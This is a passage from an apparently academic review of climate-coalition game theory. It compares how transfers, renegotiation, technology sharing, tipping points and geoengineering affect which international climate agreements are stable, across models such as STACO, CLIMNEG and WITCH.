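Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg (2022), in *Self-enforcing climate coalitions for farsighted countries*, solve a similar negotiation for any number of countries. Every country foresees which coalitions would form after any refusal. A proposal can divide the coalition's payoff in any way, so transfers are possible. If governments are patient, the size of each coalition is a Tribonacci number: 1, 2, 4, 7, 13, 24, 44, 81, 149 and so on, where each number from 7 onwards is the sum of the three before it.

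A simplified version of the model shows where these numbers come from. Relative to output, a coalition of m countries puts a price on carbon m times as high as a country acting alone does. If governments are patient, each member then emits about 1/m as much. Every coalition therefore emits about as much as a single country acting alone, and world emissions depend only on the number of coalitions, k, counting a country on its own as a coalition of one. Leaving out constants, a country in a coalition of m gets a payoff of −ln m − k.

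- **Two countries** get −1.69 each together and −2 apart, so they cooperate.
- **Three countries** would get −2.10 each together. If one leaves, the other two still cooperate, and the leaver gets −2. The coalition of three fails.
- **Four countries** get −2.39 each together. A country that leaves faces three others that cannot hold together and will split into a pair and a single country. That makes three coalitions in all, and the leaver gets −3. Two countries that leave as a pair get −2.69 each. All four stay.

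When a member leaves, the others thus regroup into whatever coalitions they can sustain. This outcome lies between the views of the two schools, in which the others either keep cooperating as before or all stop.

The resulting coalitions can be very large, with as many as 149 members among 195 countries. But their size doesn't rise smoothly with the number of countries. Seven countries can all cooperate, while six can form a coalition of at most four.

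The result is less informative about transfers. The countries in this model differ in capital, productivity, fuel reserves and the cost of green investment, but warming damages the same fraction of output in each. The model therefore largely lacks the differences in benefits that made transfers so powerful in the linear game. The basic version also assumes that agreements are irreversible and that everyone suffers an infinite loss if the negotiations never end. Vosooghi and colleagues show that the Tribonacci result still holds when countries can renegotiate.

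### Tipping points and shared technology

In *Long Coalition Leads to Shrink?*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) return to internal and external stability but let regions join or leave at any time as the planet warms. Their model includes tipping points, which are abrupt and irreversible changes in the climate. Above a threshold temperature, further warming makes such a change more likely, and if it happens, every region suffers a fixed loss.

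Members in this model share technology instead of paying each other. Sharing multiplies each member's benefit from production by 1 + τ. The value of τ grows with the coalition's share of the world's production benefits, so a larger coalition has more to offer each member.

Coalitions may start out large, but they shrink as temperatures rise. Warming increases the gain from free riding faster than it increases the gain from full cooperation. The threat of a tipping event makes stable coalitions even smaller. After an event, they grow for a while and then shrink again.

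Zhu and colleagues prove that sharing technology and penalising outsiders are equally effective at the same strength in a simplified model with identical regions. In their numerical results for differing regions, sharing supports larger coalitions than penalties do. They also calculate the minimum rate of sharing that would keep every region in the coalition as the world warms.

The main limit on transfers is that they cannot turn a deficit into a surplus. Shared technology avoids this limit because it adds to what the members have to divide, and it gives outsiders nothing. But sharing is free in the model, and a region whose companies would lose a lead over their competitors might want to be paid to share.

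## STACO with optimal transfers and renegotiation

In CLIMNEG, transfers that start from exit payoffs could stabilise a coalition of four of the six regions. STACO is a harder test because three of its twelve regions (the USA, the EU and Japan) benefit greatly from abatement, and each would rather another region paid for it. Under conventional sharing rules, no coalition of more than four regions was stable.

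Nagashima, Dellink and colleagues (2009), in *Stability of international climate coalitions*, used a newer version of STACO, in which costs and benefits change over time, to compare five arrangements:

- no transfers
- tradable emission permits in proportion to initial emissions
- tradable emission permits in proportion to future emissions
- shares of the surplus in proportion to emissions
- optimal transfers, with shares of the surplus in proportion to exit payoffs

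Under the last arrangement, every member gets its exit payoff multiplied by the same factor, which is at least 1 if the coalition has a surplus. Only these transfers stabilised larger coalitions, some of which included both the USA and China. The other transfer rules stabilised small coalitions at best, and permits based on initial emissions stabilised none. The grand coalition was unstable under every arrangement.

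### Which year's emissions count

A member's assigned abatement is what it would emit without a climate policy minus the permits it receives. A member that abates more than this can sell its spare permits, and one that abates less must buy more.

In an invented example of how this can go wrong, countries A and B each emit 100 today. Without a policy, A would still emit 100 in the future, while B would emit 300. Together they cut the future total from 400 to 320, and B makes 70 of the 80 units of cuts because abatement is cheaper there.

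| Permits in proportion to | A's permits | A's emissions | B's permits | B's emissions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's emissions | 160 | 90 | 160 | 230 | B buys 70 permits from A |
| Future emissions | 80 | 90 | 240 | 230 | A buys 10 permits from B |

If permits are based on today's emissions, B makes most of the cuts and also has to pay A. On those terms, a fast-growing country with cheap abatement, such as China, has little reason to join.

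Nagashima, Dellink and van Ierland, in *Dynamic Transfer Schemes and Stability of International Climate Coalitions*, had already found this problem in STACO. When they based permits on a single year's emissions, some payments flowed in counter-intuitive directions and no coalition was stable. When they based permits on each region's expected emissions over the whole century, two pairs were stable: the EU with China, and Japan with India. The stability of even a two-member coalition can therefore depend on whether payments adjust as its members grow.

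Lessmann and colleagues cite the 2009 comparison to support a broader warning that transfers which ignore strategic incentives are unlikely to improve an agreement and may damage it.

### What optimal transfers achieve in one agreement

Weikard and Dellink worked out which coalitions optimal transfers can stabilise if the twelve regions negotiate once for the whole century. They found 108 stable coalitions, with up to six members, after leaving out any that are worse for everyone than another stable coalition. The best one consists of the USA, Eastern Europe, China, India and the dynamic Asian economies. It closes 46 percent of the payoff gap.

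The payoffs below are in billions of dollars over the century, discounted to the present. The last column gives what a member would gain by leaving or an outsider by joining.

| Region | No cooperation | With the best coalition | Transfer received | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 1,117 | 1,603 | −663 | −9 |
| China | 298 | 415 | +452 | −2 |
| India | 268 | 485 | +83 | −3 |
| Dynamic Asian economies | 136 | 261 | +64 | −1 |
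| Eastern Europe | 71 | 138 | +64 | −1 |
| EU (outside) | 1,240 | 2,595 | – | −274 |
| Japan (outside) | 943 | 1,933 | – | −207 |

The USA pays all the transfers, and more than two-thirds of the money goes to China, which cuts its emissions by half in the first year. Without the transfer, China's payoff would be negative. The EU and Japan pay nothing, and their payoffs more than double. Outsiders as a group get 78 percent of what the coalition adds to world welfare.

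The coalition is stable only by a tiny margin. The members' gains from staying add up to about 16 billion dollars, out of a joint payoff of about 2,900 billion. If their true exit payoffs were just 1 percent higher than the model predicts, no division of the joint payoff could give every member as much as it would get by leaving. Estimates of climate damage are far less accurate than that. The number of stable coalitions is somewhat reassuring, because the second-best one achieves almost as much with the EU in place of the USA and the energy exporters in place of the dynamic Asian economies.

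All ten of the best coalitions include China. Each also includes either the USA or the EU, but not both, and none includes Japan. This matches the linear formula, in which a coalition with two similar beneficiaries has almost no surplus.

The coalition's effect on the climate also makes the 46 percent look less impressive. The coalition lowers the stock of carbon dioxide in 2110 from 680 to 659 gigatons, which is 31 percent of the reduction the grand coalition would achieve by lowering it to 612.

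### How renegotiation changes the stability test

So far, leaving a coalition has had no consequences for later agreements. Weikard and Dellink divide the century into commitment periods and let each region decide at the start of each period whether to join. Their test works backwards:

1. In the last period, there is no later agreement to lose, so the usual stability test applies. Several different coalitions may pass it.
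2. In the first period, a region that leaves gets its usual exit payoff, because the other members carry on until the period ends.
3. When the regions renegotiate, they can form a coalition that is bad for the leaver. The harshest threat available is the stable coalition that gives it the lowest payoff.
4. A member of the first coalition therefore compares its total payoff over both periods if it stays with its total payoff if it leaves.

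Let πᵢ be member i's payoff in the first period and π′ᵢ its payoff in the second. S₁ and S₂ are the coalitions that the countries plan to form, and Wᵢ is the stable second-period coalition that is worst for i. The member stays if

πᵢ(S₁) + π′ᵢ(S₂) ≥ πᵢ(S₁ without i) + π′ᵢ(Wᵢ)

Transfers can satisfy this condition for every member of S₁ if it holds for their combined payoffs. With the surplus σ as before, the combined condition is

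σ(S₁) + Σ [π′ᵢ(S₂) − π′ᵢ(Wᵢ)] ≥ 0

The first coalition can therefore have a deficit, as long as its members together stand to lose at least that much in the second period. Outsiders face a similar test, but Weikard and Dellink show that it adds little difficulty, because if an outsider would gain by joining under their rule, the enlarged coalition is internally stable too.

The one-period rule is no longer optimal for two reasons. First, it pays every member at least its exit payoff. A coalition with a deficit can't do that, but members who fear a later loss will accept less. Second, it lets the second coalition share its surplus in any way, even though money paid to newcomers in the second period does nothing to keep the first coalition together. Weikard and Dellink therefore give the whole second-period surplus to regions that belong to both coalitions and pay newcomers only their exit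 payoffs.

### A two-period example

Suppose the four countries a, b, c and d from the earlier example play their game twice. All four together earn 17⅔ per period, but their exit payoffs add up to 18⅔, so the grand coalition is 1 short.

In the second period, the coalition of countries a, b and c is stable, and country a receives 4 1/9 if the members share the surplus equally. The coalition of c and d is also stable, but country a then receives only 1. The countries plan to form the three-member coalition in the second period, unless country a leaves the grand coalition in the first period, in which case they plan to form the pair.

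The grand coalition can now pay b, c and d their full exit payoffs of 7, 3 and 4⅓, and give a the remaining 3⅓, which is 1 less than its exit payoff. Country a then faces this choice:

| In the first period, a | First-period payoff | Second-period coalition | Second-period payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stays | 3⅓ | a, b, c | 4 1/9 | 7 4/9 |
| leaves | 4⅓ | c, d | 1 | 5⅓ |

So country a stays. If any of the others left, the coalition of a, b and c would still form in the second period, so the leaver would gain nothing. All four countries cooperate in the first period, although no transfers could achieve this in a single period.

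The threat to punish a is the weak point. If c and d carry it out, they earn 1 between them. If they forgive a instead, c gets 1 7/9 as a member of the larger coalition and d gets 4⅓ as an outsider. Weikard and Dellink's standard of credibility excludes a punishment only if every country would prefer another stable coalition. The coalition of c and d passes because b, which gets 6 outside it, would not prefer another. But c and d are the ones who would have to cooperate, and both have good reason to let a back in.

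### The grand coalition in the first period

Weikard and Dellink ran STACO with one round of renegotiation, held after anything from 10 to 90 years. These are the best results:

| Renegotiation after | Members of the first coalition | Share of the gap closed over the century |
|---|---|---|
| (Never) | 5 | 46% |
| 10 years | all 12 | 52% |
| 20 years | all 12 | 59% |
| 30 years | 11 (all except the EU) | 62% |
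| 40 years | 9 | 60% |
| 50 years | 8 | 57% |
| 60 years | 6 | 54% |
| 70 years | 6 | 52% |
| 80 years | 5 | 49% |
| 90 years | 5 | 47% |

The grand coalition is stable in the first period if the regions renegotiate after 10 or 20 years, because most of the century's gains then still lie ahead and a region that leaves has a lot to lose. If they renegotiate later, a region has less to lose by leaving, and the first coalition is smaller.

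In the last period, cooperation always falls back to the same five regions as in the game without renegotiation. The grand coalition therefore raises the century's total gain less than one would expect from its size. With renegotiation after 20 years, the world gets the full gain from cooperation for 20 years and 46 percent of it for the remaining 80. A slightly smaller coalition that lasts 30 years produces a larger total gain.

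Weikard and Dellink define their test for any number of periods but apply it only to two. More periods could help sustain cooperation. With three periods, all four countries in the example could cooperate in the first two. If country a left at the start, the others could hold its payoff over the remaining two periods to 5⅓, compared with 7 4/9 if it stayed. Whether this would work in STACO depends on how severe the available punishments are. Shorter periods would also give a country that leaves less time to free ride.

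Good transfers still matter when regions can renegotiate. If they renegotiate after 50 years, they close 57 percent of the gap under Weikard and Dellink's rule, but only 25 percent under a rule that ignores exit payoffs.

### Who pays for the larger coalition

Renegotiation lets two large beneficiaries that would not both stay in the same coalition take turns joining and paying the other members. In the best sequence with renegotiation after 50 years, Japan pays other members 668 billion dollars in the first half of the century while the USA stays outside. In the second half, the USA pays 295 billion dollars and Japan stays outside.

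Renegotiation after 30 years is best for the world as a whole, but its results are harsher for some regions. Six of the eleven first-period members then leave the coalition: Japan, the other rich countries, the former Soviet Union, the energy exporters, Brazil and the rest of the world. All six end up worse off than under a single agreement for the whole century, though still better off than with no cooperation. Japan's total falls from 1,933 to 1,635 billion dollars, while the USA's rises from 1,603 to 2,641 billion. The USA receives 323 billion in transfers during the first period because it belongs to both coalitions. Governments that expected to be among the six would have good reason to oppose a renegotiation clause.

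The punishment also has to be severe. Japan could gain 650 billion dollars by leaving at the start, on top of a first-period payoff of only 353 billion. It stays only if leaving would cost it at least 650 billion in the second period, about half of the 1,282 billion it expects then. In the game without renegotiation, Japan's payoff falls by about half when the best coalition is replaced by no cooperation. This suggests that the threat against Japan is to abandon most cooperation for the remaining 70 years.

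Weikard and Dellink call their approach cautious because they assume that countries leave whenever it pays and that the other members keep cooperating. This is true within a period, but between periods their result needs something close to the collapse that Chander and Tulkens assume. The main difference is that Weikard and Dellink's punishing coalition is stable once it has formed. It is still hard to believe that eleven regions would give up most of the benefits of cooperation for 70 years because Japan had free-ridden for 30.

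Large coalitions can also form with less reliance on chosen punishments. Vosooghi and colleagues calibrated a version of their farsighted model to real data and found much larger treaties than those that pass the internal and external stability tests.

### Sharing technology

Members can also share technology, as they do in Zhu and colleagues' model. *Technology Spillovers and Stability of International Climate Coalitions* (Nagashima and Dellink, 2007) uses STACO to test whether shared knowledge about cutting emissions makes coalitions more stable. It measures each region's technology by its GDP per ton of carbon dioxide. Japan ranks highest, followed by the EU, while the USA and China rank relatively low. Each year, a region's abatement becomes slightly cheaper because of what it learns from others.

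The regions in these runs make transfers through permits based on their expected emissions, and any member can veto a newcomer.

| How knowledge spreads | Stable coalitions | World payoff with the best one, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 13 | 6,705 |
| To every region equally | 13 | 7,560 |
| Also between members | 14 | 7,584 |
| Also from members to outsiders, at a lower rate | 11 | 7,590 |

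The best coalition is the USA and China in every case. When knowledge spreads to every region, the world payoff rises by 13 percent, but the stable coalitions stay the same because countries get the knowledge whether or not they join. Sharing knowledge between members raises the payoff by only another 0.3 percent. It also makes one more coalition stable, Japan with the EU and the dynamic Asian economies, because what Japan learns from the EU is enough to keep it from leaving.

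When outsiders also learn from members, three pairs stop being stable: Japan with the former Soviet Union, and the rest of the world with either Japan or the EU. Regions such as China and India want to join these pairs, and the existing members no longer veto them. No larger stable coalition replaces these pairs.

The benefit to members in these runs is very small. If a partner has a tenth of the world's technology in 2110, learning from it lowers a member's abatement costs by an extra 0.05 percent a year. Nagashima and Dellink concede that they have little evidence for this rate, so they also tried rates up to ten times as high. The largest stable coalitions then had four members. One consisted of Japan, the EU, the dynamic Asian economies and the rest of the world. A coalition of only the USA and China still achieved more. These two kept out Japan and the EU, whose large benefits from abatement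 would have obliged them to abate more than they wanted.

Other ways of modelling knowledge made little difference. In a variant where members learned only from the most advanced member, the coalition of the EU and China did slightly better than that of the USA and China. The membership rule mattered much more. When outsiders could join freely, only two pairs remained stable, the EU with China and Japan with India. The same two pairs had been stable under permits without technology sharing.

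Nagashima and Dellink tested shared technology only with permits, so these results don't show whether it would help alongside better transfers. The best coalition under optimal transfers has a surplus of just $16 billion, so a modest extra benefit for members would make it much more secure.

Later models have given technology a larger role. In *Environmental agreements, research and technological spillovers*, Eichner and Kollenbach (2022) model countries that invest in research and renewable energy as well as choose their emissions. They found that stable coalitions can grow if members cooperate on research or transfer technology to one another. *Luring others into climate action*, by contrast, predicts that 40 percent fewer countries would sign an agreement that shared its clean-energy innovations with non-members, although the non-members would later adopt the clean technology.

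## Five models compared: how far transfers enlarge coalitions

Under a single agreement, the best coalition that transfers can hold together closes 46 percent of the payoff gap in STACO and about 95 percent in CLIMNEG. The two models differ in their regions, costs, damages and discount rates, so it is hard to tell which of these explains the different results. In 2015, Lessmann and colleagues ran the same stability tests on five models, including newer versions of both.

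### How the models differ

The other three models are MICA, which adds international trade in goods; WITCH, which describes the energy sector in detail; and an updated version of RICE. Damages are given as a percentage of world output.

| Model | Regions | Average interest rate | Damage in 2100, no cooperation | Damage in 2100, full cooperation | Region with the most to gain from abatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
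| MICA | 11 | 5.3% | 5.8% | 3.8% | China |
| STACO | 12 | 4.2% | 7.8% | 4.0% | Europe |
| CLIMNEG | 6 | 1.5% | 3.2% | 1.9% | Rest of the world |
| WITCH | 13 | 5.4% | 9.3% | 4.9% | Sub-Saharan Africa |
| RICE | 6 | 5.0% | 1.6% | 1.5% | Rest of the world |

A dollar of damage a century from now counts as 23 cents today at CLIMNEG's interest rate, but as only half a cent at WITCH's. For the last column, Lessmann and colleagues removed one region at a time from the grand coalition and measured how far the coalition's carbon price fell. The price falls most when the region with the highest marginal damages leaves.

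The models differ much less on costs. China and India can cut emissions a lot at a given carbon price in every model, and Japan can cut very little.

Because damages differ so much between the models, the countries that would free ride differ too. Without transfers, a coalition of the rich OECD countries is unstable in all five models. In MICA and CLIMNEG, the USA would stay in the coalition, but in the other three it would leave. Japan would stay in the coalition in MICA and STACO but leave in CLIMNEG. Only Europe would stay in all five, because it has fairly high damages and does little of the abating.

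### Coalition sizes with and without transfers

Each cell in the middle three columns gives the size of the largest coalition and the largest share of the payoff gap that any coalition closes.

| Model | Fully stable, no transfers | Internally stable, no transfers | Potentially internally stable | Best share of the abatement gap with transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICA | 3 of 11; 9% | 4 of 11; 24% | 6 of 11; 47% | 31% |
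| STACO | 2 of 12; 3% | 2 of 12; 7% | 9 of 12; 68% | 59% |
| CLIMNEG | 2 of 6; 77% | 2 of 6; 77% | 6 of 6; 100% | 100% |
| WITCH (seven coalitions tested) | 2 of 13; 5% | 2 of 13; 5% | 4 of 13; 38% | 17% |
| RICE | none | 2 of 6; 6% | 2 of 6; 11% | 12% |

The fairest comparison is between the third and fourth columns, because potential internal stability ignores whether outsiders want to join. On that basis, transfers roughly double what the best coalition achieves in MICA and increase it almost tenfold in STACO.

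Lessmann and colleagues overstate the results when they conclude that transfers designed to counter free riding achieve "about half or more" of what full cooperation would, in both welfare and abatement. Only STACO and CLIMNEG meet that standard on both measures. MICA roughly meets it for welfare but not for abatement, and WITCH meets it for neither. RICE falls far short on both, and transfers don't enlarge its largest coalition.

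RICE's low damages alone shouldn't keep coalitions small, because halving every region's benefits in the linear abatement game doesn't change which coalitions are stable. Low damages do make cooperation less valuable, since even the grand coalition barely reduces damage in 2100.

The method is a more likely explanation. In STACO and CLIMNEG, a dollar is worth the same to every region, so testing a coalition only requires adding up payoffs. In MICA, WITCH and RICE, an extra dollar is worth less to a richer region, so the researchers had to search for transfers of consumption in each period that would keep every member in. For WITCH and RICE, they simplified the search by holding discount rates fixed. Lessmann and colleagues concede in a 2014 draft that this leaves the procedure very constrained. They also write that the grand coalition can be held together in three of the five models, but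 their table contradicts this. That sentence may be left over from an earlier calculation. Either way, the search could have missed transfers that would have worked, so the RICE and WITCH figures should be read as minimums.

WITCH also takes so long to solve that the researchers tested only seven coalitions, of which five passed. The two that failed must be the OECD coalition, with five regions, and the grand coalition, with 13, because both are larger than the largest coalition that passed. The researchers therefore tested no coalitions of six to twelve regions, so we can't infer from "4 of 13" whether any of those would pass.

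### Why STACO stops short of all twelve

Dellink, de Bruin and colleagues (2015), in *STACO Technical Document 3*, published the payoffs behind the newer version of STACO. Full cooperation raises the world's total payoff over the century from 17.0 to 58.6 trillion dollars. Europe and Japan get almost three-quarters of that gain. Yet this is what each region would gain by leaving the grand coalition, in billions of dollars:

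| Region | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|
| China | +2,383 |
| Rest of the world | +2,239 |
| High-income Asia | +1,350 |
| Russia | +1,269 |
| Middle East | +1,066 |
| India | +714 |
| Brazil | +669 |
| Rest of Europe | +652 |
| USA | +575 |
| Other high-income countries | +564 |
| Japan | −1,429 |
| Europe | −1,783 |

Ten regions need a total of 11.5 trillion dollars to stay in the full coalition. Europe and Japan would pay at most 3.2 trillion, which leaves a deficit of about 8.3 trillion. Europe gains over 16 trillion from full cooperation, but if it left, the other eleven regions would keep cooperating and it would keep nearly all of that gain. It is therefore willing to pay only a ninth of its gain to stay.

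### What the best figures leave out

The largest coalition need not achieve the most. Lessmann and colleagues report the maximum size, abatement and welfare separately, and each may belong to a different coalition, so STACO's nine-member coalition may not be the one that closes 68 percent of the gap. In CLIMNEG, a pair of regions closes 77 percent without transfers because one of them is "the rest of the world", which does much of the planet's cheap abatement. The best coalition without that region closes only 21 percent.

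Potential internal stability also doesn't show whether outsiders would want to join. Lessmann and colleagues found that STACO's best coalition is also externally stable, and CLIMNEG's grand coalition has no outsiders. They don't report whether the other three models' best coalitions would survive open membership.

### Why the usual permit rules destroyed stable coalitions

The comparison also tests conventional ways of allocating emission permits within a coalition. Lessmann and colleagues converted each allocation into money at the coalition's carbon price and counted how many coalitions were internally stable:

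| Permits in proportion to | MICA | STACO | CLIMNEG | WITCH | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No transfers) | 54 | 23 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Initial emissions | 6 | 3 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Population | 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The inverse of initial emissions | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The inverse of GDP per head | 4 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| (Best possible transfers) | 481 | 2,130 | 55 | 5 | 7 |

In 17 of the 20 combinations of rule and model, fewer coalitions were stable than with no payments. Only one combination increased the number of stable coalitions.

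A payment can break up a coalition. Suppose one member gains 300 by staying and another would gain 200 by leaving. Any payment between 200 and 300 from the first to the second keeps both in. A payment of 400 makes the first leave, and a payment in the opposite direction gives the second even more reason to leave. Permit rules cause both problems because they base payments on the carbon price and each member's spare permits, which have little to do with what members would gain or lose by leaving.

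Lessmann and colleagues measured both mistakes across all the potentially internally stable coalitions. For STACO, they found:

| Permits in proportion to | Members whose payment goes in the right direction | Average size of transfers, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| (Transfers that match exit payoffs) | 100% | 532 |
| Initial emissions | 41% | 866 |
| Population | 56% | 1,537 |
| The inverse of initial emissions | 57% | 3,968 |
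| The inverse of GDP per head | 75% | 2,770 |
| Emissions without climate policy | 54% | 195 |

Most of these rules get the direction right about half the time, as random guessing would. The rule based on GDP per head does better, but it transfers five times as much money as stability requires.

In CLIMNEG, a transfer rule needs to get both the direction and the size of payments right. Permits based on initial emissions send 87 percent of payments in the right direction, and the average transfer is 12 trillion dollars, compared with the 8 trillion needed. This is the only combination of model and rule that made more coalitions stable. Permits based on the inverse of initial emissions do nearly as well on direction, at 85 percent, but they move 58 trillion dollars and leave no coalition stable.

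Lessmann and colleagues say that stabilising transfers are relatively small in all the models. They are small compared with transfers under most of the permit rules, but the average ranges from 2 billion dollars in RICE to 8.3 trillion in CLIMNEG, which discounts the future least.

### Who pays

In most of the models, the regions that suffer most from climate change tend to pay transfers. The correlation between a region's marginal damages and how often it receives money is −0.96 in STACO, −0.91 in CLIMNEG and −0.80 in MICA, all statistically significant despite the small number of regions. In RICE the correlation is a weak −0.19. Only WITCH has a positive correlation, +0.27, but it is based on just five coalitions and isn't significant.

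The linear formula predicts this. The results give less support to the other half of the paper's conclusion, that the money goes to regions with cheap abatement. The correlation between abatement potential and receiving money is positive only in STACO and WITCH, and it isn't significant in either. In CLIMNEG it is −0.86 and significant, so the regions that can abate most tend to pay. "The rest of the world" has the highest damages and the cheapest abatement in that model, and it would stay in the grand coalition even without transfers.

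Transfers based on exit payoffs can therefore require poor countries to pay rich ones. In STACO the big payers are rich, but in CLIMNEG the biggest beneficiary is a region that includes India and Africa. A government there could reasonably object to paying others to stop damage it did little to cause.

### Why CLIMNEG now holds all six regions

In Carraro, Eyckmans and Finus's *Optimal transfers and participation decisions in international environmental agreements* (2006), transfers could hold together a coalition of at most four of CLIMNEG's six regions. With the data that Bréchet and colleagues used a year later, the maximum was five. In the 2015 comparison, 55 of the 57 coalitions of two or more regions have a surplus, including the grand coalition.

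Lessmann and colleagues don't explain the change, but the most likely cause is the discount rate. The version that Bréchet and colleagues used discounted the future at 1.5 percent in developed regions and 3 percent in developing ones. The 2015 version uses 1.5 percent everywhere, so damage a century from now counts more than four times as much for a developing region as it did before.

That changes which region has the most to gain from abatement. The Chander–Tulkens transfers divide the world's gain in proportion to marginal damages, so the payoffs in the CLIMNEG section reveal each region's share in the older version. The 2015 figures are relative to the rest of the world:

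| Region | Share of marginal damages, older version | Damage indicator, 2015 version (highest = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| USA | 37% | 0.33 |
| EU | 27% | 0.23 |
| Rest of the world | 17% | 1.00 |
| Japan | 7% | 0.06 |

The older version had the usual obstacle: two large beneficiaries of similar size, the USA and the EU. The rest of the world had less than half the USA's share. In the newer version, the rest of the world has three times as much to gain as the USA, so it loses a lot if cooperation weakens and is unlikely to find another region to pay in its place.

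This can't be the whole explanation. Even with the new damage figures, the grand coalition still has a deficit under the linear formula, because the other regions' benefits are too large for the index of concentration to reach its threshold. But CLIMNEG isn't linear, and the project had also recalibrated the model's carbon cycle and temperature equations. Without runs that change one thing at a time, nobody can tell how much each revision contributed.

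Higher damages alone don't seem to be enough to enlarge the coalitions that transfers can hold together. Bréchet and colleagues tested this on the older version by raising the exponent in every region's damage function by half, so that damage rises more steeply with temperature. The world's gain from full cooperation tripled, but the best coalition that transfers could hold together was still the same group of five. The surplus rose for 38 coalitions and fell for 19, and six coalitions that had been potentially internally stable no longer were. In another test, they halved the pace at which China's economy becomes less carbon-intensive. That barely changed the world's gain from cooperation, but it reduced the surplus of 23 of the 26 coalitions without China.

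The grand coalition in CLIMNEG is therefore stable under one set of assumptions, and its stability also depends on treating "the rest of the world" as one player.

### WITCH and the price of ambition

Two earlier studies with WITCH reached more pessimistic conclusions about the grand coalition. *The Incentives to Participate in and the Stability of International Climate Coalitions* (2009) found that neither the grand coalition nor any smaller coalition large enough to matter appeared stable, even with transfers. The researchers revised this conclusion in *Incentives and Stability of International Climate Coalitions* (Bosetti, Carraro and colleagues, 2011), where stability depends on how much weight the model gives the future.

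The model has two settings for the pure rate of time preference, which is how much less a government values wellbeing just because it comes a year later. The settings are 0.1 percent, close to the value in the British government's Stern Review, and 3 percent. All results below assume high damages. The last column gives the concentration of greenhouse gases in parts per million of CO2 equivalent.

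| Time preference | Members | Can transfers hold it? | Concentration in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | All 12 regions | No | 546 |
| 0.1% | All except Sub-Saharan Africa | No, by a small margin | 603 |
| 0.1% | Nine or ten regions (five coalitions) | Yes | 598–612 |
| 3% | All 12 regions | Yes | 672 |

At a rate of 0.1 percent, full cooperation is worth 477 trillion dollars to the members, but together they would need 680 trillion to match what each could gain by free riding. At 3 percent, cooperation is worth 133 trillion and they would need only 35 trillion. Lowering the rate from 3 to 0.1 percent multiplies the gain from cooperation by 3.6 and the total gain from free riding by 19.

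Bosetti and colleagues say this confirms Barrett's point that cooperation is hardest when there is most to gain. In the linear game, the size of the gain doesn't affect stability, so steep abatement costs are a plausible explanation for the result. In WITCH, abatement becomes much more expensive in every region once the carbon price passes about $150 per ton. A coalition that cares about the distant future pushes its members into that range, where leaving saves a member a lot of money.

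The 3 percent figures imply a surplus of nearly 100 trillion dollars, yet the paper lists ten of the twelve regions as better off leaving. For both to be true, China and Latin America together would have to gain at least that much by staying, out of a total gain of 133 trillion. The two sets of figures may not measure quite the same thing, so the finding that transfers could hold the grand coalition together at 3 percent deserves some caution.

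The coalitions of nine and ten regions are the more useful result. They are far larger than any found in WITCH in the 2015 comparison, and they keep concentrations well below the level that the grand coalition chooses at 3 percent. They may not be the best available, because the researchers tested only groups that could plausibly meet an ambitious target. The researchers also left Africa out of every partial coalition, reasoning that if any region stayed out, Africa would claim the right to do the same.

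Bosetti and colleagues also calculated that if the industrialised countries accepted a 3 percent loss in the discounted value of their consumption, they could pay every other region its exit payoff and keep the grand coalition together even at the lower rate. The industrialised countries would then be giving up more than they could gain by leaving, so the coalition would no longer be self-enforcing.

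The 2015 version of WITCH also uses 3 percent, at least initially, but in that version transfers could not hold the grand coalition together. The Middle East and North Africa, Sub-Saharan Africa and non-EU Eastern Europe were among the regions with the most to gain by leaving in the 2011 results, but in the 2015 comparison they prefer to stay, partly because they earn more from oil exports as members.

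One reason may be how the coalition weights its members. The main runs in 2011 used weights that put abatement wherever it is cheapest. The 2015 version weights members equally, and because a dollar matters more to a poor region, poor regions have to abate less. When Bosetti and colleagues tried weights based on population, the pattern of free riding reversed in a similar way, and Africa became the only region that wanted to stay. So a modeller's choice about fairness inside the coalition can determine which regions need to be paid.

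### What newer damage estimates change

In *How empirical uncertainties influence the stability of climate coalitions*, Meya, Kornek and Lessmann (2018) note that numerical coalition models often assume certainty, even though governments negotiate under uncertainty. Uncertainty about who suffers climate damages can matter as much as uncertainty about total damages.

Dellink and colleagues list an alternative set of benefit shares for earlier versions of STACO. It cuts the EU's share from 24 to 6 percent and raises India's from 5 to 17 percent and the rest of the world's from 7 to 23 percent. With these shares, poor regions rather than rich ones would probably pay the transfers. The grand coalition would still fail in the linear game with equal costs, because benefits would be spread even more evenly (a concentration index of about 0.13 instead of 0.16).

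Estimates of total damage have risen. *SRM on the table* (Pezzoli, Emmerling and Tavoni, 2023) uses a newer model related to RICE, with 17 regions and a damage function under which 3°C of warming costs about 11 percent of world output. It examines 1,853 coalitions, each with just over half of the world's GDP, so that losing any member would take the coalition below half. None was internally stable without transfers. Larger damages evidently don't remove the need for transfers, but the study doesn't test whether transfers would work.

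It does test one form of geoengineering, spraying sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. If members can use it, between 91 and 229 of the coalitions become internally stable, depending on how harmful the side effects are. Pezzoli and colleagues assume that only a coalition with more than half of world GDP is powerful enough to do this, so any member that leaves ends the programme and loses its benefits. This deters members from leaving in a way that ordinary abatement does not, although most of the cooling then comes from the sulphur and little from extra cuts in emissions.

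A climate catastrophe can have a similar effect if it strikes at a known temperature. *Climate thresholds and heterogeneous regions* (Emmerling, Kornek and colleagues, 2020) added such a threshold to a conceptual model and two numerical ones and found that it can produce large stable coalitions. According to the journal version (2021), cooperation is most promising when the threshold lies between 2.5 and 3°C. Europe, the USA and China are then often pivotal, meaning that if one of them left, the others would give up on ambitious cuts and the world would cross the threshold. That lowers their exit payoff. Regions that aren't pivotal become more likely to free ride, because the remaining members will keep warming below the threshold without them. The result depends heavily on the threshold and on the structure of the model.

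## Payments to outsiders, trade penalties and actual climate funds

Payments among members can't hold together a coalition that has a deficit. Other designs change the payoffs themselves. Members can pay outsiders to abate, or put tariffs on outsiders' exports so that staying out costs more. Governments have also promised poorer countries money for climate policy, but on very different terms from those in the models.

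### A club that buys new members

Sælen, in *Side-payments*, simulates a climate club that starts small and pays others to join. The model has 141 countries, counting the EU as one, and each member spends 1 percent of its GDP on cutting emissions. The main unknown is the benefit-cost ratio, which is how many dollars of climate damage the world would avoid per dollar spent if every country joined. The club grows in steps:

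1. One or a few "enthusiastic" governments start the club and cut their emissions.
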